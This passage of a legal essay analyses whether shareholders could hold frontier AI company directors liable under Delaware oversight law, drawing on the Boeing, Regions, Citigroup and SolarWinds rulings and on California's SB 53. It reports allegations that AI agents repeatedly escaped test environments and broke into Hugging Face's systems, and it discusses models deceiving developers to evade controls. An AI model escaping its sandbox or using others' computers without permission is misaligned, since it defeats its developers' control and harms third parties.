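The warning in the Boeing complaint that was closest to the accident concerned removal records. Federal rules require Boeing to document the parts that workers take off an aircraft, but the crew that removed the door plug bolts did not do so. The board's compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned letters of investigation and formal notices from the aviation regulator. But the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what those notices were about, so Zurn held that this red flag had not reached the board.

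This result is harsh, because a director who learns that a regulator has opened formal proceedings can ask what they are about. But failing to ask is easier to describe as carelessness than as bad faith, and carelessness is not enough for oversight liability.

A chief executive's extinction estimates would probably meet this test, since it is hard to imagine a director of a frontier AI company who has never heard them. Shareholders would still need to allege facts showing that the directors had. In *Brewer v. Turner*, McCormick (2025), the head of the Court of Chancery, refused to count public information as a red flag where the complaint did not show that the board had learned of it. That case concerned Regions Bank, which paid $191 million over illegal overdraft fees.

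OpenAI's published warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks would probably pass too, for the same reason. Internal incident reports are harder to use as red flags. California's complaint leaves open whether OpenAI ignored the earlier signs of escape or missed them. If the staff missed them, the directors can't have seen them, and if the staff ignored them, shareholders would still have to show that the news reached the board. Zurn set aside several accounts of retaliation against Boeing whistleblowers because the plaintiffs never alleged that the directors knew about them. An engineer's warning that never gets past a manager doesn't support a red-flag claim, even if it proves accurate. If the company had no way to pass such warnings upward, shareholders could bring a different kind of oversight claim, arguing that the board had no reporting system, as in the Blue Bell ice cream case.

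### Lawbreaking or coming trauma

A red flag must alert directors that their company "was violating the law or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", according to a 2023 case that Zurn quotes. The second half of that phrase matters a great deal for AI, because a company can do something very dangerous without clearly breaking any law. In a case about the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, the Delaware Court of Chancery similarly said that directors and officers may not consciously ignore evidence that the company is suffering or will suffer harm. But Zurn also cites a 2024 ruling that requires the ignored risks to be obvious legal violations. The two standards are hard to reconcile, and much depends on how judges separate business risk from legal risk.

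Boeing's directors knew that many experienced workers had left during the pandemic and that the company faced what one report called the "Toughest Recruiting Environment in Decades". Inexperienced workers make mistakes, and some of them did leave out the bolts. Zurn still treated such reports as news of general business risk.

An estimate that AI has a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity is more general still. It concerns a whole technology and contains no allegation that anyone broke the law, so it would be a stretch to conclude from it that one company was "headed for" a trauma of its own. In the Regions case, McCormick considered letters from April 2020 in which two US senators urged fifteen banks, including Regions, to stop charging overdraft fees during the pandemic. McCormick found no cause for alarm in the letters because they contained no threat of regulatory action and no claim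 that Regions had broken the law. The extinction statement that three AI chief executives signed in May 2023 was likewise a general appeal and contained no accusations.

A warning about AI-powered cyberattacks is closer to a red flag because it at least identifies the kind of trauma that might occur, but it doesn't show whether this company is heading for one. A report that the company's AI agents have broken into somebody else's computers is much stronger evidence that it is. It may be unclear whether a company breaks the law when its software does this without instructions, but any director can foresee lawsuits, penalties and angry customers.

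### A clear need to act

A red flag must also create "a need to act so clear" that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. The most revealing example in the Boeing ruling is stamping, which is how workers certify that they have completed a manufacturing step properly. Some workers were stamping incorrectly. The audit committee's 2023 report showed that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that efforts to fix it had not yet meaningfully reduced it.

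Zurn did not regard this as a red flag either. Management had studied the causes, found that many employees were confused about the process, and increased training. In Zurn's view, the reports described a risk managers were already working on and contained no request for the board to act. The opinion calls such warnings "yellow flags", a term from a 2016 ruling about the bank Capital One.

Lawyers have read this part of the ruling as good news for directors. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley conclude that reports about problems under active repair may show that an oversight system is working. Their firm represents the Boeing defendants, so they have reason to read the opinion generously, but the opinion does support their conclusion. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors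 and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden, partners at another firm, also read the ruling as taking a narrow view of what counts as a red flag. They add that the facts were unusually favorable to the directors, including years of work on safety and an accident with only minor injuries.

It is very hard to say what an extinction estimate requires a board to do. The directors might stop training new models, hire more safety researchers, lobby for regulation, or carry on because they believe a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. People who take the estimate seriously disagree about which response is right, so even a loyal director could fail to see a clear need to act.

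The cyberattack warnings call for a more definite response, namely precautions. OpenAI assured the public that it had taken them, but the California Attorney General alleges that they were inadequate and that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies. If the allegations are true, the shareholders would have evidence of a poor effort, which falls far short of a conscious refusal to make one. Delaware's cybersecurity cases also weigh against the shareholders. In 2021 the Court of Chancery declined to treat as red flags the updates Marriott's board received about security weaknesses at Starwood, a hotel chain Marriott had bought.

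Whether an incident report counts as a red flag depends almost entirely on what else is in it. If directors learn from a report that agents escaped from a test, that nobody knows how, and that testing continues as before, they need to respond. If the same report also includes an explanation and a list of repairs already under way, it starts to resemble Boeing's reports on stamping.

The losses of control that OpenAI admitted may or may not count as red flags, depending on how managers reported them to the board. If managers took each one to the board as an emergency, the directors would have had dozens of occasions to act. If managers put them in a quarterly chart with a plan to bring the number down, the chart would resemble Boeing's figures for debris per aircraft, which Zurn treated as routine. Repetition alone would not make the chart a red flag, since Boeing's stamping problem had also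 persisted for years.

### Resemblance to the harm

In a footnote, Zurn traces the last requirement to a 2016 case about the chip designer Qualcomm. South Korea's competition regulator had fined the company $208 million in July 2009 for abusing its market power, and Japan's regulator ordered it to change its license agreements two months later. In February 2015 China's regulator reached similar conclusions about Qualcomm's business there, and the company paid about $975 million. A pension fund for firefighters in Melbourne, Florida, sued the directors, arguing that the earlier rulings were red flags. Most of the board knew about the rulings, it said, because most had signed the securities filings that disclosed them.

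In *Melbourne Municipal Firefighters v Jacobs*, the judge, Montgomery-Reeves (2016), wrote that the harm to the company must be "sufficiently similar" to the misconduct that the red flags implied. This is because the board's deliberate inaction must have caused the harm. If directors ignore a warning about one problem and the company then fails because of an unrelated one, their neglect did not cause the loss.

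The requirement did not decide the case. Qualcomm's troubles in Korea and China looked very similar, and both regulators objected to royalties on expired patents. Montgomery-Reeves assumed that the earlier rulings were red flags and dismissed the suit because the fund had not shown bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in March 2017, in a brief order that adopted the lower court's reasons, according to the law firm Shearman.

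The idea had some precedent in 2016. Montgomery-Reeves cited a 2012 case about a series of accidents at a silver mine. According to Potter Anderson's summary of that ruling, *South v. Baker*, the judge noted that the shareholders had not alleged any connection between the accidents or said what anyone had told the directors about them. Later judges applied the requirement strictly. After a gas disaster at one subsidiary of the utility company NiSource, shareholders pointed to safety violations at another. Sidley's *Board’s Good-Faith Oversight of “Mission Critical” Risks Insulates Directors from “Caremark” Claim* explains that the court rejected the comparison in 2022, partly because the violations involved different employees in a different state.

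Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing. The reports about debris, unapproved parts, missing tools and pressure on safety inspectors all described real hazards, but the shareholders did not connect any of them to the missing bolts. Borrowing a phrase from the NiSource case, Zurn wrote that a general risk is not a red flag "of a specific corporate trauma". Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that often advises boards, highlights this point in its summary of the ruling.

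Judges phrase the test differently. Montgomery-Reeves compared the harm with the misconduct that the warning implied, and an extinction estimate fails that version because it implies no misconduct. McCormick asks whether the warning would have put a reasonable observer on notice of the risk of the trauma that followed. That version is easier for plaintiffs to meet, but an observer who hears that AI might kill everyone learns very little about whether a company's agents will break into a website next month.

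The cyberattack warnings come much closer to counting as a red flag. OpenAI predicted cyberattacks using AI, and one happened. Its lawyers could reply that it warned about criminals misusing AI, not about its own agents escaping from a test, and a judge persuaded by the NiSource reasoning might agree. The lawyers could not make that argument about an internal report from June 2026 of agents leaving the same test environment.

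By the same logic, the Hugging Face breach is now a strong candidate for a red flag if OpenAI's agents later attack a hospital or a bank. It would be a weak one if OpenAI's chatbot helped a user make a pathogen, because that would be a different kind of failure, even though the harm would be far worse.

### Extinction and the smaller accident

Better wording can't make an extinction warning match the harm in a lawsuit, because nobody could sue after an extinction. Every oversight suit that quotes such a warning will be about something smaller, such as a hacked platform or several hundred deaths from a pathogen, and a judge will have to compare that harm with the predicted end of humanity.

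Shareholders can reasonably answer that the size of the predicted disaster shouldn't matter. The reports to Boeing's board concerned defects that might have killed hundreds of people, while the door plug failure injured eight. Zurn compared their causes and did not reject any report for being too grave. Under that approach, an extinction warning could resemble a much smaller accident if it explained how the disaster would happen. "Our agents may act outside human control and we cannot reliably stop them" describes what happened at Hugging Face quite well, whether the speaker had in mind a stolen file or human extinction.

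A probability estimate alone doesn't explain how a disaster would happen. Amodei's 25% estimate, for example, covers so many kinds of disaster that a judge can't match it to a particular accident.

A person can expect a great disaster without expecting small ones first. They might fear a sudden catastrophe that gives no earlier sign, or one that a rival company causes. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, put the risk of extinction above 10% but considered current models low-risk. A director who believed both statements would have had less reason to expect an accident with a current model.

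A routine memo reporting that AI agents in testing sometimes access systems they should not would help the shareholders' case more than any number of extinction estimates.

### Warnings in combination

Shareholders can use an executive's extinction estimate to show how directors must have understood a later, more specific report, without claiming that the estimate is itself a red flag. Suppose a board reads that several AI agents left a test environment overnight. Directors of an ordinary software company might take this for a bug, but directors whose chief executive has spent years saying that AI could escape human control would recognize an early form of the danger the executive had described. If they did nothing, it would be harder to believe that they thought they were doing their job.

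This is a good argument because red flags matter in these cases only as evidence of the directors' state of mind. McCormick quotes an earlier opinion's description of them as "a proxy for pleading knowledge". A general warning can be part of that evidence even if it would prove nothing alone.

The Boeing ruling is discouraging, though. Boeing's directors knew of something much worse than an interview: two fatal crashes, after which the company had promised prosecutors, regulators and shareholders that it would change. If background knowledge could make a routine report look urgent, it should have done so here, but Zurn didn't give it that effect. She treated the crashes largely as the reason the board set up so much oversight, and the claims against the directors failed because of that oversight.

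The ruling still leaves room for the argument. Most of the reports to Boeing's board came with management's plans for fixing the problem, and many had nothing to do with missing bolts. Zurn did not have to consider a board that received a specific warning about the failure that later caused the harm, without a plan for fixing it.

McCormick's Regions ruling is more helpful to shareholders. In July 2018 the Federal Reserve published a bulletin about unfair overdraft practices, and the bank's directors discussed it the following February. McCormick doubted that the bulletin was a red flag "standing alone". In November 2019 a former senior lawyer at the bank sent it a draft complaint that explained why the fees were illegal and alleged that executives were deliberately keeping them until they could replace the revenue. McCormick thought it reasonable to infer that the directors understood the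 bulletin's importance after this. Nine of the fourteen directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, so the shareholder could sue without asking the board.

McCormick also treated public information as supporting evidence. Settlements by other banks and published guidance from regulators were not red flags, but they strengthened the inferences a judge could draw from what the board had read. An AI executive's public statements could be used the same way. In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court declined to hear an early appeal in *John M. Turner, Jr. v. Katherine Richards Brewer* (Seitz, 2025), finding no exceptional circumstances that would justify one. That decision leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it.

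McCormick called the lawyer's whistleblower complaint the "most powerful red flag" in the case, and the weaker warnings mattered because of it. Yim and colleagues are therefore a little too generous to plaintiffs when they read the ruling as holding that several warnings, none of them a red flag alone, can become one in combination. Weinstein, Richter and Ranga, in *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*, say more precisely that the other events counted together with the complaint. They add that Delaware judges have often refused to treat such complaints as red flags, because an accusation does not prove wrongdoing. But this one was detailed, and it came from someone whose job had been to identify legal risks.

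The weaker warnings also had to closely match the problem at issue in the lawsuit. The directors had discussed a federal order against another bank, USAA, whose misconduct had caused customers to pay overdraft fees. McCormick rejected the order as a red flag because USAA had broken the rules in different ways, even though both cases involved overdraft fees. An estimate of the odds of extinction is much more remote from a cyberattack on Hugging Face than the USAA order was from the other bank's overdraft fees.

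In an AI case that followed the Regions pattern, shareholders would have no red-flag claim without a counterpart to the lawyer's complaint. A hypothetical example is a June 2026 letter from the head of a safety team, telling OpenAI's directors that agents were escaping from tests and using other people's computers, and that managers had refused to pause the work. OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks would then help to show that the directors understood where this could lead. Altman's remarks about the end of the world would not be necessary, but they might help a little by showing that the directors had reason to take any loss of control seriously.

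## Lawful risk-taking and lawbreaking

If a safety team's letter about escaping agents reached a board, its force would depend heavily on whether it described a danger or a violation of law. Delaware judges treat the risk of loss from lawful activity as business risk and leave it to directors, but they do not let directors knowingly tolerate violations of positive law. Unless a law forbids building a dangerous product, a company that continues to build one despite a stated chance of catastrophe is taking a business risk.

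### Why judges leave risk to directors

The leading case came out of the 2008 financial crisis. Citigroup had about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) when the US housing market fell. Its shareholders sued the directors for ignoring warning signs. In *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, Chandler (2009), then head of the Court of Chancery, dismissed the oversight claims.

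Chandler reasoned that companies earn returns by taking risks, and that a huge loss does not prove that anyone judged the risk badly. A judge who already knows the outcome can rarely tell whether the directors misread the odds or read them correctly and were unlucky. If directors had to pay for such losses, they would avoid risks that shareholders want them to take.

The red flags the shareholders cited were mostly public warnings. In May 2005 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that the housing market seemed to be nearing the "final, feverish stages of a speculative bubble". Mortgage lenders later went bankrupt, and rating agencies downgraded bonds. Chandler held that these signs, which pointed to a worsening market rather than wrongdoing at the company, showed at most that the directors had made bad business decisions.

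An AI executive's extinction warning has the same weakness, because it also describes a danger that a whole industry has created. Shareholders would answer that Krugman was an outsider, while the executive runs one of the companies creating the danger. That difference is real, but Chandler objected to the content of the warnings, and his objection would apply to an insider too. A risk estimate may even help the directors. If they discussed the 10% figure and went ahead, they weighed a known risk against an expected return, which is the kind of decision Chandler wanted to protect.

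A more recent case involved ProAssurance, which insured doctors against malpractice claims. It had mostly covered small practices until it took on TeamHealth, a national company with more than 18,000 clinicians. Claims rose and an outside actuary grew pessimistic, but a senior manager called the actuary's view "debatable". In 2020 the company announced that it had set aside too little money. In *In re ProAssurance Corp. Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, Will (2023) dismissed the shareholders' suit and wrote, "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." When Will had asked at the hearing whether the company had done anything illegal, the shareholders' lawyer said it had not.

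The distinction between lawful risk-taking and lawbreaking depends on who should decide whether a risk is worth taking. Directors are usually better placed than judges to decide that about a lawful risk. When a legislature has banned something, it has already made the decision, and directors cannot reverse it just because the illegal course would be more profitable.

The line between lawful risk-taking and lawbreaking also reflects whose interests an oversight claim protects. Zharov (2023), in *In Search of the Caremark Junction*, points out that outsiders want a company to obey the laws that protect them whatever the cost, while shareholders want only as much compliance as the threat to the company justifies. These interests align when the company becomes legally liable for harming outsiders, so Zharov treats legal liability, or a potential breach of regulation, as a precondition for a successful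 claim. The public's fear of an AI catastrophe does not give shareholders a claim until it harms the company, most likely through legal liability.

### How a rule changes the case

Misreporting a drug trial creates a legal risk separate from the business risk that the drug will fail. Clovis Oncology was developing a lung cancer drug, and its shareholders alleged that managers reported results in a way the trial's rules did not allow, while the board ignored the signs. In October 2019 the Court of Chancery let the oversight claim proceed. The judge distinguished the risk to a company "inherent in its business plan" from compliance with positive law, including regulators' requirements. Potter Anderson's *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* notes that overseeing compliance with such requirements matters most at a "monoline" company, which depends on a single line of business.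 Anthropic and OpenAI fit that description much better than Alphabet does.

No such rule existed in the SolarWinds case, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in 2022. The facts were embarrassing for the directors. The full board never discussed cybersecurity between October 2018, when the company went public, and the discovery of the hack in December 2020. One committee heard a single briefing on the subject. The company used the password "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019. Its share price fell by almost 40% after the attack became public.

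The judge dismissed the suit despite calling cybersecurity "mission critical" for online service providers, the phrase used in the Blue Bell case. The shareholders had not credibly alleged that SolarWinds broke the law. Their best evidence was the federal securities regulator's guidance on how companies should disclose cyber risks and a stock exchange's guide for directors. Neither set security requirements for SolarWinds. Without a legal requirement, the judge wrote, deciding how much to spend on preventing crime by outsiders is "the quintessential board function".

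Voluntary AI safety standards would probably meet the same response. The best known in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. Stanford Law School concedes that the framework is not positive law, though a court might use it to judge whether a board had any reasonable system.

### The "extreme hypothetical"

No Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk when SolarWinds was decided, but the judge in that case could "envision an extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith would lead to it. In the 2009 Citigroup ruling, Chandler likewise wrote that shareholders might succeed "under some set of facts". Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009), a commentary from a law firm that represented Citigroup's side, describes that ruling as both the birth announcement and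 the obituary of a duty to oversee business performance.

Catastrophic AI risk is an obvious candidate for the extreme hypothetical in SolarWinds. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* calls it "certainly plausible" that an AI application could qualify, given how extreme some of the risks are. But the post mistakes the hypothetical for a test of whether a risk is mission critical. The judge had already accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical, and the hypothetical concerned whether directors could be liable for neglecting such a risk when the company had broken no law.

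Shareholders have a better argument, which is that the usual case for letting boards gamble assumes limited losses. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies can absorb the failure of one and may want each to take bold risks. That investor cannot diversify against human extinction or the collapse of the economy, because either would destroy the rest of the portfolio too. Chandler's worry about hindsight is also weaker when a company's own leaders named the danger in advance.

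The shareholders could also distinguish the crime in SolarWinds. The judge doubted that an attack by outside hackers had a close enough connection to the board. When a company's own agents attack somebody else's computers, no outside criminal stands between the directors and the harm. (In the pathogen case there is one, so the doubt would remain.)

The arguments against treating catastrophic danger as enough for the extreme case are stronger. The hypothetical in the SolarWinds opinion depends on "bad faith actions of directors", not on the size of the danger. Vice Chancellor Will read it this way in the ProAssurance case, adding that even in an extreme hypothetical, shareholders would have to show bad faith through a sustained failure of oversight. By that standard, a board whose product might end civilization could fall well short of the extreme case, while an insurer's board could meet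 it by acting in bad faith.

Another problem with the argument about unlimited losses is that any actual lawsuit will follow a smaller accident. The shareholders would be asking a judge to abandon the usual deference because of a much larger disaster that did not happen. Investors could diversify against the losses from the accident itself. The financial crisis also did enormous damage beyond Citigroup, yet Chandler did not second-guess the bank's directors.

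Recent rulings mostly decline to hold directors liable for business risk alone. Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith* describes a suit against the directors of B. Riley, an investment bank that lost money on a deal whose central figure was later implicated in a securities fraud elsewhere. The court held that falling forecasts and debt downgrades were not red flags because they did not indicate illegality. In the 2026 Boeing case, Zurn wrote that directors are not liable "merely because a general risk materialized". But the court also accepted that a red flag can point to a coming corporate trauma instead of lawbreaking, so a business risk might still be serious and specific enough to require a response.

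Chandler wrote in his opinion that a director acts in bad faith by consciously disregarding an obligation to be reasonably informed about the business and its risks. He did not limit this to legal risks, so directors who chose not to learn about safety problems might be liable even if every experiment was lawful.

The other route for shareholders is to find a law that the company broke. (OpenAI's and Anthropic's status as public benefit corporations might add a duty to consider public safety, but it is not a ban on dangerous models.)

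### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. As enacted, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The statute defines catastrophic risk much more narrowly than most people would. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of several forms. The model might give expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without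 meaningful human oversight. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user. The pathogen case could fit this definition. Amodei's 25% estimate is too vague to match it. (A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, although it is often what shareholders care about most.)

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures its unreleased models, and manages the danger from using models internally. The requirement to follow the framework is the most important provision for an oversight claim because it can turn a company's own safety promises into legal obligations. If a framework commits the company to stopping a test whenever agents escape, and managers let the test continue, they have broken California law as well as company policy.

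SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban gives executives some reason to keep speaking frankly, but an honest prediction of disaster does not violate it.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many of the 80-plus losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted may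 therefore not have been reportable.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Under the statute, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, although Stanford Law School attributes them to the Office of Emergency Services. A $1 million fine would hardly be a corporate trauma for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Shareholders would need to show a larger loss and would use the violation as evidence that the directors had tolerated lawbreaking.

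The violation would also have to resemble the harm, as Zurn required in the Boeing case. For example, skipping a biological weapons test that the framework required is closely related to a later biological attack, while filing an incident report two weeks late has little to do with one.

SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's internal governance, but it does not require directors to form a safety committee or approve each model. Large developers must, however, give certain safety employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. This could matter a great deal to directors, since shareholders often lose oversight suits because they cannot show that a warning reached the board.

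SB 53 does not set a maximum level of acceptable risk. In principle, a company could comply by publishing a framework that tolerated a 10% chance of catastrophe, following it and reporting its incidents on time. Building a model under that framework would still be a business decision.

### Whether SB 53 anchors the oversight duty

Stanford Law School's essay on self-improving AI argues that SB 53 gives the oversight duty a basis in statute. If the statute covers a company, the essay argues, a judge need not extend the Blue Bell reasoning from food to software, because safety is now a matter of legal compliance. Large companies with many products cannot avoid the duty by calling the risk a small part of their business, since the statute applies to them anyway.

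The argument is persuasive up to a point. After SB 53, a covered company's board can no longer treat catastrophic risk as purely a business matter. It needs some way to learn whether the company has a framework and follows it. But the argument covers only the duties in the statute. A board that ensured full compliance and then approved a reckless training run would still have overseen the company's legal obligations well.

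The essay cautions that a failure to report does not automatically prove bad faith, and Stanford Law School advises shareholders to treat SB 53 as "one factor" in a detailed factual record. The essay also compares a board whose lawyers never mentioned the statute with one that ignored its lawyers' explanation of it. Both have governed badly, but only the second has a bad-faith problem. The statute does not help shareholders of a company whose models fall below the computing threshold.

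The essay recommends that a company's top lawyer present the safety of self-improving systems to the board as a legal and safety obligation. This is sensible advice for a company that wants good oversight. Awkwardly, though, under Delaware law, the more the directors' records treat such systems as an efficiency project, the closer the case comes to SolarWinds and the harder it is for shareholders to plead bad faith.

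### New York and the European Union

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. A chief executive's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe would then have been evidence about whether a release was lawful. The governor negotiated changes before signing the act in December 2025, and the amended version drops the ban and largely follows California's approach.

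The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These duties fall on the company, so a board's job is to make sure someone carries them out. A company that meets these duties can still lawfully release a model that its makers consider dangerous.

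The dropped ban would also help directors sued in Delaware. A legislature considered prohibiting unreasonable catastrophic risk but chose to require disclosure instead, so a judge may be reluctant to create a similar prohibition through the law of directors' duties.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. The developer must test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for Alphabet would be more than $10 billion, which would plainly be a corporate trauma.

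European law is the most useful of these regimes to shareholders because it imposes a duty to mitigate. A developer that identified a serious risk and did nothing could break the law even if it published everything. But the act does not define how much mitigation is enough, and it does not ban a model merely because some danger remains. An argument about whether a company's safeguards were adequate would soon resemble a dispute over business judgment.

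A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail and is more explicit about boards. Companies that sign it commit to assigning oversight of systemic risk, for example to a risk or audit committee of the board. By the reasoning in SolarWinds, the code is not positive law, but breaking it could be evidence that a company also broke the act. Delaware judges can take foreign law into account, as the Qualcomm case showed.

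### Computer intrusion

SB 53 and its counterparts regulate how companies manage AI risk. Older laws against breaking into computers cover the harm itself, so they more closely fit an event like the Hugging Face breach. The violation and the corporate trauma would be the same event, so shareholders could easily show that the two resembled each other.

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and California's equivalent requires a person to act knowingly. If nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to attack Hugging Face, it is hard to identify anyone who had the required intent or knowledge. An AI agent may pursue a break-in very deliberately, but no settled rule attributes its purpose to the company that runs it.

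This defense gets weaker with repetition. Managers can say the first escape surprised them, but if they keep running the same test after twenty escapes, a prosecutor could argue that they knew what would happen and chose to let it. The same facts would help shareholders argue that the directors knowingly allowed the company to keep breaking the law. The prosecutor's argument would be new, and a judge might well decide that even repeated carelessness is not an intentional intrusion.

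These laws do not require a board to perform any specific task. They also do not prohibit a company from building a model that is very good at hacking and testing it on the company's own machines, or on anyone else's with permission.

### The laws that shareholders choose

An Alphabet shareholder's lawsuit shows which laws plaintiffs currently find most useful. Phil Rosen filed *Rosen v. Pichai* in federal court in San Jose on November 11, 2026, against 13 directors and officers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), Rosen alleges that they adopted "an unlawful business strategy" of training AI on pirated works and extracting people's voiceprints without consent. The voiceprint claims rely on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to notify people and get a written release before collecting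 biometric data. Rosen also alleges that the directors violated federal rules on what companies tell shareholders before a vote.

Rosen asks for damages and for better oversight of compliance with copyright and biometric law. According to Bot Mutiny, his case does not rely on the extinction warnings from Google DeepMind's leader and researchers, though he could have quoted them.

It makes sense for a shareholder to plead copyright infringement rather than catastrophic risk, because they can point to a statute, an owner of the copied work and a court that can award damages. Google had already faced copyright suits over its AI models since July 2023, and Rosen says it settled an earlier biometric case for $100 million. An earlier derivative suit against Alphabet's leaders relied on antitrust law and ended in a settlement, according to The Star's *Google to spend $500 million revamping compliance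 in shareholder settlement* (2025). No shareholder can point to a comparable list of judgments and settlements for catastrophic risk.

Copyright law is less clear-cut than Will's phrase suggests. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use, a lawful exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Rosen emphasizes "pirated datasets", which keeps the case closer to the clearer violation. If the directors reasonably believed that a practice was lawful, a later ruling against it would not prove that they knowingly broke the law.

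Rosen also has to prove what the directors knew. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a complaint built around a "tidal wave of litigation", but lawsuits are only accusations. In a 2019 case that Will cites, about J.C. Penney's price comparisons, the court dismissed an oversight claim despite a consumer lawsuit and continuing complaints, because the shareholders had no specific facts showing that the directors knew of a violation. Suits against other AI companies are even weaker evidence. Like the other banks' settlements in the Regions case, they could only support an inference.

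Rosen had brought a very similar case against Apple's board in August. Bottini & Bottini's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) lists ten copyright suits against other companies and calls the litigation "blazing red flags". The investigation behind the complaint drew on sources including regulatory filings, press releases and news reports. The shareholders in the Boeing and ProAssurance cases lost even though they had obtained internal company records before making their arguments.

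Apple, however, is a California corporation, and California gives directors less protection. Bottini & Bottini point out that an exculpation clause there cannot protect a director who recklessly disregards their duty when they knew, or should have known, of a risk of serious injury to the company. A public risk estimate could help prove that knowledge, and the shareholders would not have to show that the neglect was deliberate. Most frontier AI companies are Delaware corporations, so their shareholders cannot use this rule.

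## What the words prove about the speaker and the board

To use an executive's interview against the board, a Delaware shareholder must show four things: that a court can consider the interview, that the executive meant what they said, that the executive knew of a duty to act on it, and that at least half the directors knew as much. The first is usually easy to show, but shareholders with far better evidence than an interview have failed to show the last.

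### Getting the words before a judge

Most oversight suits end at the motion to dismiss, when the judge asks only whether the facts in the complaint, if true, would support a claim. Shareholders don't have to prove anything at that stage, so the rules of evidence hardly matter and they can quote the interview. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* series, Yehonatan Shiman writes that an oversight claim involving a public company's director went to trial on July 16, 2025, perhaps for the first time in Delaware's history. Meta's shareholders were asking for $8 billion in that case, and the parties settled the next day.

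Quoting an interview carries a risk, though, because the defendants can show the judge the rest of it. Zurn explains in a footnote to the 2026 Boeing opinion that a judge may read the documents a complaint relies on, to check that it describes them accurately, and may take notice of facts in a company's public securities filings. Boeing's directors used this rule to give her well over a hundred exhibits, many of which showed managers working on the problems the shareholders had listed. If a complaint quotes only the part of Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, his lawyers can point the judge to the part about great companies.

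If a case goes to trial, the main obstacle is hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered as proof that it is true. Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Delaware's rules follow closely, an opposing party's statements are not hearsay. A plaintiff may use a defendant's own words against that defendant, even if they were opinion and the defendant had no first-hand knowledge. An executive therefore can't keep out a 25% estimate by arguing that it was a guess.

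Under the same rule, a statement counts against a company if the company authorized the speaker to talk about the subject, or if an employee made it while still employed there and it concerned a matter within the scope of the job. A chief executive's interview about AI risk almost certainly qualifies. Hubinger's estimate probably does too, although it was personal, because the rule does not require Anthropic's approval. Altman's 2015 remarks are good evidence against Altman but hard to use against OpenAI, which did not yet exist.

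In a derivative suit, the company is a defendant only in name, and the real defendants are the directors. The rule doesn't help much there, because a chief executive is the company's agent, not the personal agent of each outside director, so the interview is not their statement. Shareholders can get around this by offering the interview to show that the directors knew their chief executive had put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, not that the odds really are 10%. Used that way, the interview is not hearsay, and it suits a red-flag claim, which is about what the directors knew. But the shareholders still have to prove that the directors heard it.

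A federal judge ruled on several items of this kind before the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, excluded a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's firing and deposition testimony that quoted it. The order allowed testimony about an article in *The Economist* because the witnesses, former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had written it. It also excluded a former OpenAI executive's social media posts of May 17, 2024, about why he had left, because he had just stopped working for OpenAI and his words no longer counted as the company's. The executive was almost certainly Leike, who posted his reasons that day.

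Shareholders should therefore get the recording of an interview rather than rely on a news story about it, as Florida and the nonprofits did with Altman's joke. Leike's email to the board, which he wrote while he still worked at OpenAI, would also be easier to use than his posts.

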